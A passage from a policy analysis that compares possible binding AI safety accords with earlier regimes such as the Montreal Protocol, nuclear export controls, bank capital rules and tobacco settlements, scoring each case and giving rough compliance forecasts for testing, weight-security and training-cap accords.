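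| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce Department must persuade a court to block a model | Yes |

The SAFE AI draft is the only one of the three bills that directly addresses the pace of AI development, so it poses the greatest threat to the industry's investments. It also comes closest to meeting the demands that a coalition of nonprofits had made in September. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked for safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, giving the industry time to lobby against them, as banks did with Basel III.

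MONITOR and SAFE AI are too new to have much of a lobbying record. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called that same week for standards to keep people in control, but that is compatible with almost any bill. OpenAI had advocated licensing for powerful models a few years earlier, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The revised FRONTIER Act may be a better test of what the industry wants. The Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-industry group, praised the original version as "a serious step forward", according to Capitol Releases, when it would still have overridden state laws. If such groups oppose the new version, overriding state laws was probably a large part of what they wanted.

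### The government as customer and promoter

The government that would enforce these rules also buys AI models and promotes the companies that make them. In March 2026 the White House published a national AI framework that focused on pre-empting state rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that the administration began to take AI's security risks more seriously after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Under a June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency, which has its own interest in hacking tools, decides which models qualify for voluntary review.

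Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how these roles can conflict. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that marks a supplier as a danger to government systems. A federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

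The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the majority of the appeals court agreed. A military has good reason to worry about a supplier that could change a system it relies on. But the designation also showed other developers that a customer with regulatory powers can punish them for insisting on limits.

That may explain why Anthropic's draft bill would make the Commerce Department prove its case to a court that owes it no deference. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a hostile administration. A developer can therefore want safety rules and still resist giving officials wide discretion to enforce them. Governments often loosened controls on their nuclear exporters to help them win sales, whereas in the Pentagon dispute the developer asked for limits on its own product and the government used its power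 to oppose them.

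## Producers outside the agreement and leakage of the market

Even if Congress bound every American AI developer, companies elsewhere could still train and sell the models that the law restricted. The size of this leakage can be written as a rate:

leakage rate = rise in outside activity caused by the rule ÷ cut in activity inside it.

If the parties to a treaty cut production by 100 tonnes and outside producers respond by making 20 tonnes more, the leakage rate is 20 per cent and world production falls by 80 tonnes. At 100 per cent, the treaty only moves production to outsiders. Growth that would have happened anyway does not count, so if the outsiders had already planned to add 15 of their 20 tonnes, the rate is 5 per cent. Nobody can observe those plans directly, so most estimates of leakage are rough.

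*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how leakage happens through trade. When only some countries restrict a polluting industry, producers in the other countries gain an advantage, and emissions there rise. Restricted goods can also reach buyers through smuggling, secret production inside a party to the agreement, or suppliers and products that the rules don't cover.

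### How the ozone treaty closed off outside markets

The drafters of the Montreal Protocol expected leakage and restricted trade with non-parties. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), parties had to stop importing the main CFCs and halons (gases used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties in January 1990 and stop exporting to them by January 1993. A list of products containing these chemicals, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols, took effect in May 1992, and parties had a year to ban imports of these products from non-parties. A non-party could avoid the bans by proving that it met the treaty's limits.

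The treaty also gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when it calculated its consumption, so every tonne it sold to them counted against its own limit.

A further ban would have covered goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. In 1993 the treaty's experts advised against it. The solvent left no detectable trace on electronics, and testing other goods would have cost far more than it was worth.

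South Korea shows how much these measures could matter to an exporter. It made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mainly to markets that the trade provisions could have closed to it. It joined in 1992, a year before the parties dropped the ban on goods made with CFCs, so it may have joined partly because of a threat they never carried out.

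The pressure to join grew with each new member. Suppose a country earns 100 from exports that depend on CFCs, spread evenly across the world market, and would have to spend 50 to switch to substitutes. When the parties make up 30 per cent of the market, it would lose only 30 by staying out, so it does not join. Once they make up more than half, joining is cheaper, and its entry raises the cost of staying out for the countries still outside. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* calls this a tipping point.

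Barrett explains that countries believed the parties' threat to stop trading with outsiders because carrying it out would prevent leakage that hurt the parties. He also writes that the parties never had to carry it out. The bans were in force from 1990, so he probably means that no important producer stayed outside long enough to suffer from them. By 1997 only 24 countries, with about 120 million people in total, had not joined.

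Money may explain better than trade restrictions how the treaty reached its tipping point. Few developing countries joined before 1990, and India and China made clear they would join only in return for money. Governments set the Multilateral Fund at $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and added $80 million for those two countries. The OECD concludes that the fund was critical in bringing them in, and that the trade restrictions then made joining worthwhile for almost everyone else. That conclusion is plausible, though several other incentives were at work in the same years.

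### Smuggled CFCs and Russia's late closure

Near-universal membership did not stop illegal trade. Most industrialised countries stopped making CFCs for their own use by the end of 1995, but developing countries could continue until 2010, and old refrigerators and car air conditioners everywhere still needed refilling. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigated the traffickers undercover, describes two common tricks. Sellers labelled new CFCs as recycled, because the treaty did not limit recycled ones, or declared them as cargo bound for Latin America and then sold them in the United States.

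The profits were large because CFC-12 cost $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 in the European Union. A German company, Taifun, imported 650 tonnes of CFCs from China over three years and sold them as recycled stock from the German military. A Belgian customer became suspicious of the Chinese markings on the cylinders and had the gas tested. It contained no impurities, so it could not have been recycled.

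Estimates of the whole trade vary. The table also draws on Welch's *HFC Smuggling*, a 2017 law review article, and Clark and Newman's *Unfinished Business*, a 2001 report from the same campaign group.

| Market | Estimated illegal trade, mid-1990s | Who made or reported the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1994–95 | American authorities, cited by Environmental Investigation Agency |
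| United States | More than 9,000 tons a year | Earlier legal research, cited by Welch |
| Europe | 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year | Industry analysts, cited by Environmental Investigation Agency |
| World | 20,000 tonnes a year | The Economist, cited by OECD; also Clark and Newman |

These figures are hard to reconcile, since the highest estimate for Europe equals the estimate for the world. Some gas passed through Europe on its way to the United States, so analysts may have counted it twice. Campaigners and companies selling legal substitutes also had reasons to emphasise the problem. Seizures are little help in checking the estimates. American authorities seized 900 tonnes between 1998 and mid-2003 and secured 119 convictions or guilty pleas in the same period.

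Clark and Newman calculate that the 20,000 smuggled tonnes were more than 12 per cent of world production at the time, but this was small compared with the amount the treaty had removed. The world used about 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1980s, and by 1993 production and consumption of CFCs and halons had fallen by about 60 per cent, or very roughly 660,000 tonnes. Even if every smuggled tonne was extra production, the leakage rate would be about 3 per cent.

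The parties did not agree to license imports and exports until 1997. As enforcement improved in America and Europe, smugglers turned to developing countries, which had to freeze their consumption in 1999. Over roughly the next year, they brought about 880 tonnes of CFCs into India, equal to 12 per cent of its annual use. Much of it came through Nepal, which taxed CFC imports at 5 per cent while India taxed them at 54 per cent.

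Most of the early contraband in the United States came from Russia, which had missed the 1995 deadline. Russia reported this itself under the treaty's procedure for breaches, and the parties responded mainly by recommending financial help. Russia also agreed to export only to developing countries in the treaty and to other former Soviet states. But cheap Russian CFCs remained available, which discouraged factories in Russia and neighbouring countries from switching away from them.

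Donors eventually paid the producers to close. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) puts the total cost at $26.2 million, for plants that could make 140,000 tonnes a year. According to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*, seven companies received $17.3 million in compensation after inspectors confirmed the closures, and the bank planned to monitor the sites for five more years. The programme cost about 90 cents for each kilogram the plants had made in their last year, compared with the $35 that a kilogram could sell for in Europe.

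Russian output doubled from 14,196 tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000, just before production stopped. The producers may have been selling as much as they could before they closed, a risk whenever a payment for closure is announced in advance. The World Bank describes Russia as substantially compliant because it uses an older deadline of 2000. But production ended five years after the deadline the parties set in 1992.

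### New CFC-11 from eastern China

China had agreed to end CFC production by 2010, but emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, rose again after 2012. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the rise to eastern China. It used frequent air samples from one station in South Korea and another in Japan, along with computer models of the weather, to find where the polluted air had come from.

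The researchers found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000, with the increase coming mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* gives the worldwide rise as 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes a year, so eastern China probably accounted for about half. The origin of the rest is less certain.

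Old foam also releases CFC-11, but it is unlikely to explain the rise. Emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 were also higher than expected in eastern China, and they fell a year or two before CFC-11 did, as would happen if factories had stopped producing it. By 2019 the region's CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes a year, to 5,000, no higher than before the rise. Publicity and action by the Chinese government and industry may have caused the fall. Up to 112,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11 may remain in the region's foam and other products, from which it will slowly escape.

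This kind of monitoring works only where there are stations downwind. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* describes a similar case, in which emissions of another foam chemical rose while reported production fell. The regions with good enough measurements accounted for only about 30 per cent of global emissions, and the researchers could not find the source. Where coverage is good, scientists do not have to rely on a government's own figures. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* uses the Korean station's data to show that eastern China's emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, fell from 8,000 to 5,600 tonnes a year between 2018 and 2023.

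Monitors could not detect AI development outside an accord by sampling the atmosphere. They could see a large data centre from space and measure its heavy electricity use, but could not tell from either whether the operator was using its chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

### Suppliers and lenders that the rules missed

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, and took home centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan used them to build its own enrichment plant, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A company in Malaysia made thousands of components for the Libyan order, and traders in Dubai shipped them on. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the company said it had not known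 what the parts were for. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying some of the components diverted to Italy.

Once the designs had leaked, the network needed only a competent machine shop in a country with weaker export laws. In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council told all countries to adopt export controls, including those outside the suppliers' group.

Lending can move outside bank capital rules within a single country. A borrower who finds a bank loan too expensive can go to a lender that takes no deposits and does not have to follow the Basel standards. The economist Greg Buchak and three colleagues found in 2018 that such lenders' share of new American mortgages had nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. They attributed about 60 per cent of the growth to heavier regulation of banks and about 30 per cent to better technology, so counting all of it as leakage would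 overstate the rules' effect. Some of the risk also returns to the banks, because they lend to these companies.

### Who would be outside an AI accord

No Chinese developer signed the White House accord of September 2026, and neither did Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, Ergo. Like the cigarette makers that stayed out of the 1998 settlement, these companies can sell a competing product without accepting the same duties.

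Developers of open-weight models are not far behind. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and that Ergo trailed them by about six. The research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), before Moonshot had released Kimi's weights. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a gap of about seven months between the United States and China. These estimates compare different models and skills, and all probably understate the lead of companies that keep their strongest models private.

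An open-weight release is a particularly durable form of leakage, because no later agreement can recall the copies. As a precaution, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous version had scored 33 per cent, so even the weakened model made far more hacking ability publicly available.

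Outside developers also depend on the companies they compete with. As a shortcut, they can use distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. Anyone with access to the stronger model can collect its answers, although its owner can close accounts it suspects of doing so.

Chips are a larger dependence. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could use the same chips without importing them by renting computers in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Smuggling is another route. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate on 3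 December that traffickers were probably moving computers containing its chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

### What a twelve-month halt would do

Suppose that developers inside an accord stop improving their models for 12 months, while outsiders start 3 months behind and keep their usual pace. The outsiders draw level after 3 months and finish about 9 months ahead. More generally,

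outsiders' lead = pace × length of halt − starting gap,

where a pace of 1 means that they progress as fast as before. The table applies this to a 12-month halt.

| Outsiders' pace during the halt | Starting 3 months behind | Starting 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 months ahead | 5 months ahead |
| 50% | 3 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| 25% | Level | 4 months behind |

The result therefore depends heavily on how much outsiders rely on insiders. If outsiders progress mainly by distillation, they could catch up with the best model on the market and then slow sharply, because they would have nothing better to copy. If they rely on chips that the insiders' governments control, those governments could slow them from the start. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost overseas computing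 entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). If each release were as big an improvement as before, Moonshot would fall in the 50 per cent row, with a lead of 3 months instead of 9.

The example also assumes a complete halt. A limit on computing power alone would let insiders keep improving their models through better data and methods, as Finke points out, so outsiders would gain less ground.

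Finke considers an accord that includes both China and the NATO countries, and the danger that a country outside it buys enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so Finke suggests letting members withdraw at four months' notice. That might be short enough if the outsider starts far behind and the members notice the building work early. But an outsider only three months behind would catch up before the notice ran out.

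### Trade limits, control of inputs and payment

Governments in an AI accord could copy the ozone treaty by closing their markets to outside developers, for example by forbidding cloud companies to host those developers' models. This would hurt a developer that sells mainly abroad, but a Chinese company has a very large home market. Software written with a banned model also looks like any other software, much as a circuit board cleaned with CFCs showed no sign of them. Barrett warns that trade penalties usually become less credible as they become more severe, and that using them to enforce an agreement other countries consider unfair could start a trade war.

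Controlling inputs looks more promising for AI than it was for CFCs, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. But the longer a control lasts, the more reason its targets have to develop their own supply, as South Korea was doing with CFCs before it joined the treaty. The United States also uses chip controls to hold China back, regardless of what China agrees to. If Chinese developers cannot regain access by accepting limits, the controls may slow them but give them no reason to join an agreement. The ozone treaty's bans, by contrast, exempted any country that met its limits.

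Chip controls also do nothing about models that are already public. China's government is best placed to restrict new Chinese releases, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and promises simpler licences for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

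Paying outsiders to join the agreement on CFCs was affordable because substitutes were fairly cheap. The Multilateral Fund's $5 billion, collected over three decades, is less than 1 per cent of what four American technology companies plan to invest in 2026. A fund of that size could not compensate a leading AI developer for giving up its next model. It might persuade countries that have no such developer but could host one, especially if the offer included access to advanced models or computing power.

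Payments can also reward the wrong behaviour. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, refrigerant makers could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of their factories. Research that Barrett cites found that the credits could bring in almost twice as much as the refrigerant, which gave companies a reason to make more refrigerant. The Russian programme reduced this risk by paying only after a plant had closed. A similar deal would be harder to enforce in AI, because a developer paid to stop training could quickly start again on the same chips.

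## Scoring the AI industry against the earlier cases

The seven cases differ so much that someone could cite one of them to support almost any prediction about AI. Scoring them all on the same six features makes it harder to pick only the convenient ones. A feature scores 2 if it clearly favours compliance, 1 if it helps only partly, and 0 if it doesn't help. The scores are judgements made for this comparison. They are also made with hindsight, because anyone who scores a finished case knows how it ended.

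The concentration score counts easier supervision but not easier lobbying, so one of the checks below leaves this feature out.

| Case | Concentration | Gain from the rule | Substitute | Visibility of breaches | Control of outside supply | Home regulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 2: a few makers dominated | 2: dearer substitutes to sell | 1: known but not ready | 1: measurable in air, hard to trace to a plant | 2: trade bans, and every country joined | 2: EPA was ready to act | 10 |
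| Methyl bromide | 2: a few makers | 0: only lost sales | 1: alternatives failed on some farms | 1: natural sources mask emissions, but exemptions were public | 1: limits on trade in the gas, not in rivals' crops | 1: EPA applied the caps, but politicians backed growers | 6 |
| Nuclear exports | 1: few reactor makers, many parts suppliers | 1: less undercutting | 1: guaranteed fuel suited some buyers | 1: reactors are visible, parts are not | 1: most suppliers joined, Pakistan did not | 1: could refuse licences but wanted sales | 6 |
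| Chemical weapons inspections | 1: large firms, but thousands of plants | 1: reputation and export markets | 2: legal products could continue | 1: samples and distinctive plants help | 2: nearly universal, with trade limits | 2: willing to enforce inspections | 9 |
| Bank capital | 1: few global banks, thousands of others | 1: protection from thinly funded rivals | 1: more capital, at a cost | 0: errors show only after defaults | 1: other lenders escape the rules | 1: strong powers, unevenly used | 5 |
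| Tobacco convention | 2: five groups dominate | 0: the aim is fewer customers | 1: e-cigarettes, which are disputed | 2: packs, taxes and most advertisements are public | 1: covers legal sales, not smuggling | 1: strong powers, often unused | 7 |
| Tobacco settlements | 2: four firms had 97% of the US market | 1: an end to lawsuits, at a high price | 2: other marketing and higher prices | 1: billboards are visible, smuggling is not | 1: outsiders undercut signatories until about 2005 | 2: courts could enforce the contract | 9 |

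The row on weapons inspections covers only the chemical treaty. The biological protocol never took effect, so companies had nothing to comply with.

### How the cases turned out

| Case | Compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | High: production almost ended, despite smuggling | High: ozone-depleting chemicals are declining |
| Methyl bromide | High: the United States kept to the approved tonnages | Partial: American soil use ended about a decade late |
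| Nuclear exports | Mixed: China supplied Pakistan over American objections | Partial: fewer sales of sensitive plants, but smugglers found other routes |
| Chemical weapons inspections | High: the 2024 inspections left no unresolved doubts | Partial: Syria went on using chemical weapons |
| Bank capital | Mixed: the EU failed its review and the United States is years late | Partial: banks hold more capital, but some understated their risks |
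| Tobacco convention | Mixed: many governments adopted few of the main measures | Low: the worldwide decline in smoking did not clearly speed up |
| Tobacco settlements | High: signatories made large payments, though they disputed the amounts | Partial: costs reached smokers, but smugglers may have switched brands |

Compliance was high in four of the seven cases, and effectiveness was high in only one. Some of these grades are debatable. The grade for chemical companies relies on inspections with very little sampling, and methyl bromide could count as a late but full success.

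All three cases that scored 8 or more in total had high compliance, but only one of the four lower-scoring cases did. That case was methyl bromide, where the American government complied partly because it had obtained generous exemptions. The scores may fit the outcomes this well because they were assigned in hindsight, so the scoring needs to be tested on other agreements.

### Scores for three AI accords

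A binding accord could require AI developers to accept testing and audits, secure their model weights, or limit training. The scores are for an accord that would cover developers in the United States and its allies but not those in China.

| Feature | Testing and audits | Security of model weights | Cap on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 2: about five frontier developers | 2: the same developers | 2: the same developers |
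| Gain from the rule | 1: careful testers gain if rivals must also pay | 1: protects a closed developer's main asset | 0: no new market, and spare computing power |
| Substitute | 2: the previous model stays on sale | 1: open-weight companies need a new business | 1: existing and specialised models |
| Visibility of breaches | 1: auditors can check the tests but not prove safety | 0: outsiders rarely see weak security | 1: data centres are visible, but not what they compute |
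| Control of outside supply | 1: governments can demand tests of models sold at home | 0: outsiders publish comparable weights within months | 1: chip controls slow outsiders |
| Home regulator | 1: some powers, but no binding federal law | 1: wants to prevent theft but has imposed no general duty | 0: promotes the industry and buys its models |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Weight security and the training cap have the same total score for different reasons. Developers have some interest in protecting their weights, but outsiders can hardly check whether they do. A cap would be easier to check, but the companies and the American government have strong reasons to resist it.

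### The nearest earlier case

Totals hide such differences, so it also helps to compare the scores feature by feature. The distance between an accord and an earlier case is

distance = Σ |aᵢ − cᵢ|,

where a is the accord's score on a feature and c is the earlier case's score on the same feature. Two identical sets of scores have a distance of 0, and the largest possible distance is 12.

| Earlier case | Testing and audits | Security of model weights | Cap on training |
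|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Methyl bromide | 2 | 3 | **1** |
| Nuclear exports | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Chemical weapons inspections | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Bank capital | 3 | **2** | 4 |
| Tobacco convention | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Tobacco settlements | **1** | 4 | 4 |

A testing accord most resembles the tobacco settlements. Their scores differ only on the home regulator, because courts could enforce the tobacco contracts from the start. If the resemblance holds, developers would mostly run the tests but argue for years over vague terms, as cigarette makers and states did over "diligent" enforcement.

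Weight security is closest to bank capital, where supervisors relied on banks' own reports. A training cap is closest to methyl bromide, so governments might accept the cap in principle and then spend a decade requesting exemptions for training runs they consider critical. None of the three accords closely resembles the CFC case, which advocates of an AI treaty might most like to repeat.

Changing a disputed score can change the nearest case.

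| Change | Nearest case before | Nearest case after |
|---|---|---|
| Testing: developers gain nothing from the rule (1 becomes 0) | Tobacco settlements | Methyl bromide |
| Testing: developers test their own models, so visibility falls (1 becomes 0) | Tobacco settlements | Tie between tobacco settlements and bank capital |
| Weights: government teams test companies' defences, so visibility rises (0 becomes 1) | Bank capital | Tie between methyl bromide and nuclear exports |
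| Cap: developers gain because rivals also spend less (0 becomes 1) | Methyl bromide | Tie between methyl bromide and nuclear exports |
| Cap: China joins and both governments enforce it (outside supply and regulator become 2) | Methyl bromide | Tie between methyl bromide and CFCs |

The last change would also raise the cap's total from 5 to 8. Developers would still gain nothing from the rule, but they would have fewer competitors outside it.

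The results are less sensitive to how much each feature counts. The cap remains closest to methyl bromide when any one feature counts double. For testing, the result changes only when the home regulator counts double, which leaves the settlements, methyl bromide and nuclear exports tied. For weight security, it changes only when concentration counts double, which leaves bank capital and methyl bromide tied. Leaving concentration out ties nuclear exports with the settlements for testing and changes nothing else.

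### A test on oil tankers

After delivering their cargo, oil tankers used to take on seawater as ballast and wash out their tanks. Crews then pumped the oily water into the sea, releasing an estimated million tons of oil a year by the 1970s. *Regime Design Matters* (1994), by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, compares two rules against this practice. The first, in force from 1978, limited the oil a tanker could discharge on a voyage to one fifteen-thousandth of its cargo capacity. The second required large tankers to install ballast tanks that never carried oil, equipment for washing tanks with crude oil, or both, depending on the ship's age.

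Based on cost, shipowners should have preferred obeying the discharge limit to obeying the equipment rule, which required ballast tanks. The tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage without any return, according to Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*. Handling waste oil carefully to meet the discharge limit could save $17,000 a voyage. The industry supported the discharge limit, and most shipping states objected to the equipment rule.

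Yet owners almost always obeyed the equipment rule. At the end of 1991, 94 per cent of large tankers built before 1980 had the required equipment, as did 98 per cent of those built from 1980 onward.

Compliance with the discharge limit was much worse, though the data are weaker. In the years before the limit took effect, oil companies' own tankers discharged about three times the limit, and independent tankers about thirty times. The companies then stopped their surveys. Later studies by the US National Academy of Sciences assumed, without counting violations, that half the fleet was breaking the limit in 1981 and 15 to 20 per cent in 1989.

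Mitchell attributes the difference to how easily others could detect and stop a violation. A tanker making ten trips a year for thirty years could break the discharge limit 300 times, usually far out at sea. It could break the equipment rule only once, and its builder, its insurer and the private society that certified it would all know. Without a certificate and insurance, a tanker could not trade internationally. Ports could also detain a badly equipped ship, costing its owner several thousand dollars a day. The average fine for an illegal discharge never exceeded $7,000, and most detected violators were not fined.

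The washing equipment saved some owners money, so some of them would have installed it anyway. The ballast tanks are better evidence because nobody had a commercial reason to install them. American pressure does not easily explain their adoption. The United States had threatened to impose such a rule alone, but it accounted for less than 20 per cent of world oil imports, so owners could have installed the tanks only on ships that served American ports.

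### A test on infant formula

In 1981 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a code against promoting infant formula and other breast-milk substitutes. Companies may sell these products but should not advertise them to the public, give free samples to mothers or offer gifts to health workers. The code is a recommendation, so it binds companies only where governments turn it into law.

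*Global evidence of persistent violations of the International Code of Marketing* (Becker, Zambrano and colleagues, 2022) found 153 studies that documented violations in at least 95 countries. Of these studies, 96 reported advertising and similar promotion, 86 improper labels, and 77 free samples and gifts. Most appeared after 2010, partly because companies had begun advertising online.

The review shows that violations are widespread and persistent, but not how often companies break the code. It included only studies that reported violations, so it could not have found a country where companies complied. The rise since 2010 may also reflect more research.

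Weak national law is one likely cause. NCD Alliance's *EB158 Individual Statement* (2026) counted only 33 countries with laws that substantially matched the code, about one in six of the 194 covered by WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026). An earlier edition of that report, by WHO, UNICEF and IBFAN, describes how manufacturers and distributors tried to weaken and delay such laws.

*Outcomes of implementing the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes*, by Topothai, Cetthakrikul and Howard, found that national laws effectively restricted the promotion of formula for babies under one in public places and the media. But companies could still promote "growing-up" milk for older children, which many of the laws left out, and use similar branding to advertise their other products. AI developers could respond in the same way to a rule that covers only models above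 a certain size.

### Did the scoring predict the results?

| Feature | Tanker equipment | Tanker discharges | Formula marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 1: few shipyards, many owners | 1: the same owners | 1: few global brands, many sellers |
| Gain from the rule | 0: a large cost with little return | 1: saved oil for companies that owned the cargo | 0: less promotion |
| Substitute | 1: ready but expensive | 2: a cheap way to handle waste oil | 1: companies could sell without promoting |
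| Visibility of breaches | 2: inspectors could check in port | 0: discharges happened at sea | 1: advertisements are public, gifts often are not |
| Control of outside supply | 2: ports could detain ships from any country | 0: owners could register ships in lax countries | 1: laws cover local shops better than online advertising |
| Home regulator | 1: could delegate inspections to private societies | 0: rarely prosecuted its own ships | 0: few governments fully adopted the code |
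| Total | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Compliance | High | Low | Low |

With a total of 8 as the dividing line, the scoring is right about discharges and formula but wrong about tanker equipment. It still ranks the two tanker rules correctly, and the equipment rule is only one point short. Treating the few shipyards as the regulated companies would raise its total to 8.

Looking for the nearest case works less well. Tanker equipment is closest to the tobacco convention, which had only mixed compliance. The training cap is as close to the formula code as it is to methyl bromide, but companies often violated the code, while the American government kept to its methyl bromide limits. The nearest case is therefore more useful for spotting likely disputes than for predicting compliance. Hatz reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and similarly argues that such comparisons can warn against approaches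 that are unlikely to work, even when the two technologies are too different for a policy to transfer directly.

The tanker result suggests that the six features leave out an important one, which is whether a company can do business at all without proving that it complies. An AI accord could require cloud companies to refuse large training jobs from developers without a certificate of compliance, or make insurance depend on one. This would work better for certifying the secure hardware that holds model weights than for certifying a model's safety, because an inspector can see the hardware.

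### Why seven cases cannot separate six effects

A formula that gave each of the six features its own effect on compliance would have seven unknown numbers, one for each feature and one for the starting level. Seven cases are at best just enough to determine seven unknowns, which leaves none to test the formula.

These seven cases do not allow even that, because two pairs that each differ only in visibility give conflicting results. Nuclear exports and bank capital both had mixed compliance, while the tobacco convention scores higher on visibility than methyl bromide but had worse compliance. Read literally, the table implies that making breaches more visible has no effect in the first pair and worsens compliance in the second. The tanker rules strongly suggest that it improves compliance.

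More cases would not fully solve the problem. *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Mitchell, 2006) points out that the nature of the problem a treaty addresses influences both the rules governments write and how companies respond to them. For example, few factories made ozone-depleting chemicals, while millions of people could trade in endangered species. That made the ozone treaty easier to enforce than the wildlife trade treaty, but it also led governments to design the two treaties differently. A researcher who compares only the results may credit a treaty's design for success that came from having an easier problem.

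Mitchell recommends comparing agreements on closely related problems, such as the several treaties on high-seas tuna fishing. By that standard, the best evidence here comes from comparing the two tanker rules with each other and the two ozone chemicals with each other, because each pair involves much of the same law and many of the same governments. The comparison between cigarette makers and banks is much weaker evidence.

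### From a small count to a forecast

The record of past compliance still gives a rough starting point. Suppose that, before looking at the cases, every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the expected rate is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Four successes in seven give an estimate of 5 ÷ 9, or 0.56. The table shows how the estimate changes with the count. The last column gives the range that contains the true rate with 90 per cent probability.

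| What counts | Successes | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High compliance in the seven cases | 4 of 7 | 0.56 | 0.29 to 0.81 |
| The same, adding the biological protocol as a failure | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| The seven cases plus tanker equipment and the formula code | 5 of 9 | 0.55 | 0.30 to 0.78 |
| High effectiveness in the seven cases | 1 of 7 | 0.22 | 0.05 to 0.47 |
| The same, counting methyl bromide as a full success | 2 of 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.60 |

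Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they treat the cases as independent and as a random sample of agreements.

The scores can refine the estimate a little. The three cases that scored at least 8 all had high compliance, which gives a mean of 0.80. Of the four original cases that scored below 8, one had high compliance. Adding tanker equipment and the formula code makes that two of six, for a mean of 0.38. Hindsight probably exaggerates this gap, so moving both figures halfway back towards 0.56 is safer, which gives about 0.68 for testing and 0.47 for the other two accords.

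The forecasts below widen these figures into ranges. Those for the cap are lower than those for weight security because a cap would cost developers more and the American government has less interest in enforcing it. Each forecast looks five years ahead and assumes that a binding accord is already in force without China. "High compliance" means that nearly all covered developers do what the text requires. The effectiveness column gives the chance of a clear reduction in the harm the accord addresses.

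| Accord | High compliance | High effectiveness | Events that would raise the forecast | Events that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and audits | 55–80% | 15–35% | A law lets regulators choose the evaluators and block a release; an evaluator publishes a damaging report before a release | Developers miss the December 2026 deadline for hiring auditors; a law lets evaluators certify themselves |
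| Security of model weights | 30–60% | 10–30% | Government teams gain the right to attack companies' systems and report the results; insurers or cloud companies demand certificates | A company hides a theft for months; open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones |
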